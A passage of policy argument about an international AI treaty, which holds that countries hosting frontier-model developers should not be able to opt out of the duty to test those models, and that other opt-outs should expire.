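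The percentages also give every country equal weight, which is reasonable for some standards and badly wrong for others. Other countries would lose little if ten small ones refused a new form for reporting working conditions, but if the United States alone refused a test for frontier models, the standard would not apply to most of the leading developers, even though more than 99 percent of the parties had accepted it.

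The treaty can therefore allow opt-outs from most standards on labour, trade and documentation, provided the opt-outs expire and the previous version stays in force until they do. Countries that host frontier-model developers should not be able to opt out of the duty to test those models, only to delay adopting a new version for a short time. The United States would very likely refuse to join on those terms today. But a treaty that let it reject each new test would give other countries little more than the companies' voluntary promises already do, while making the problem look solved.
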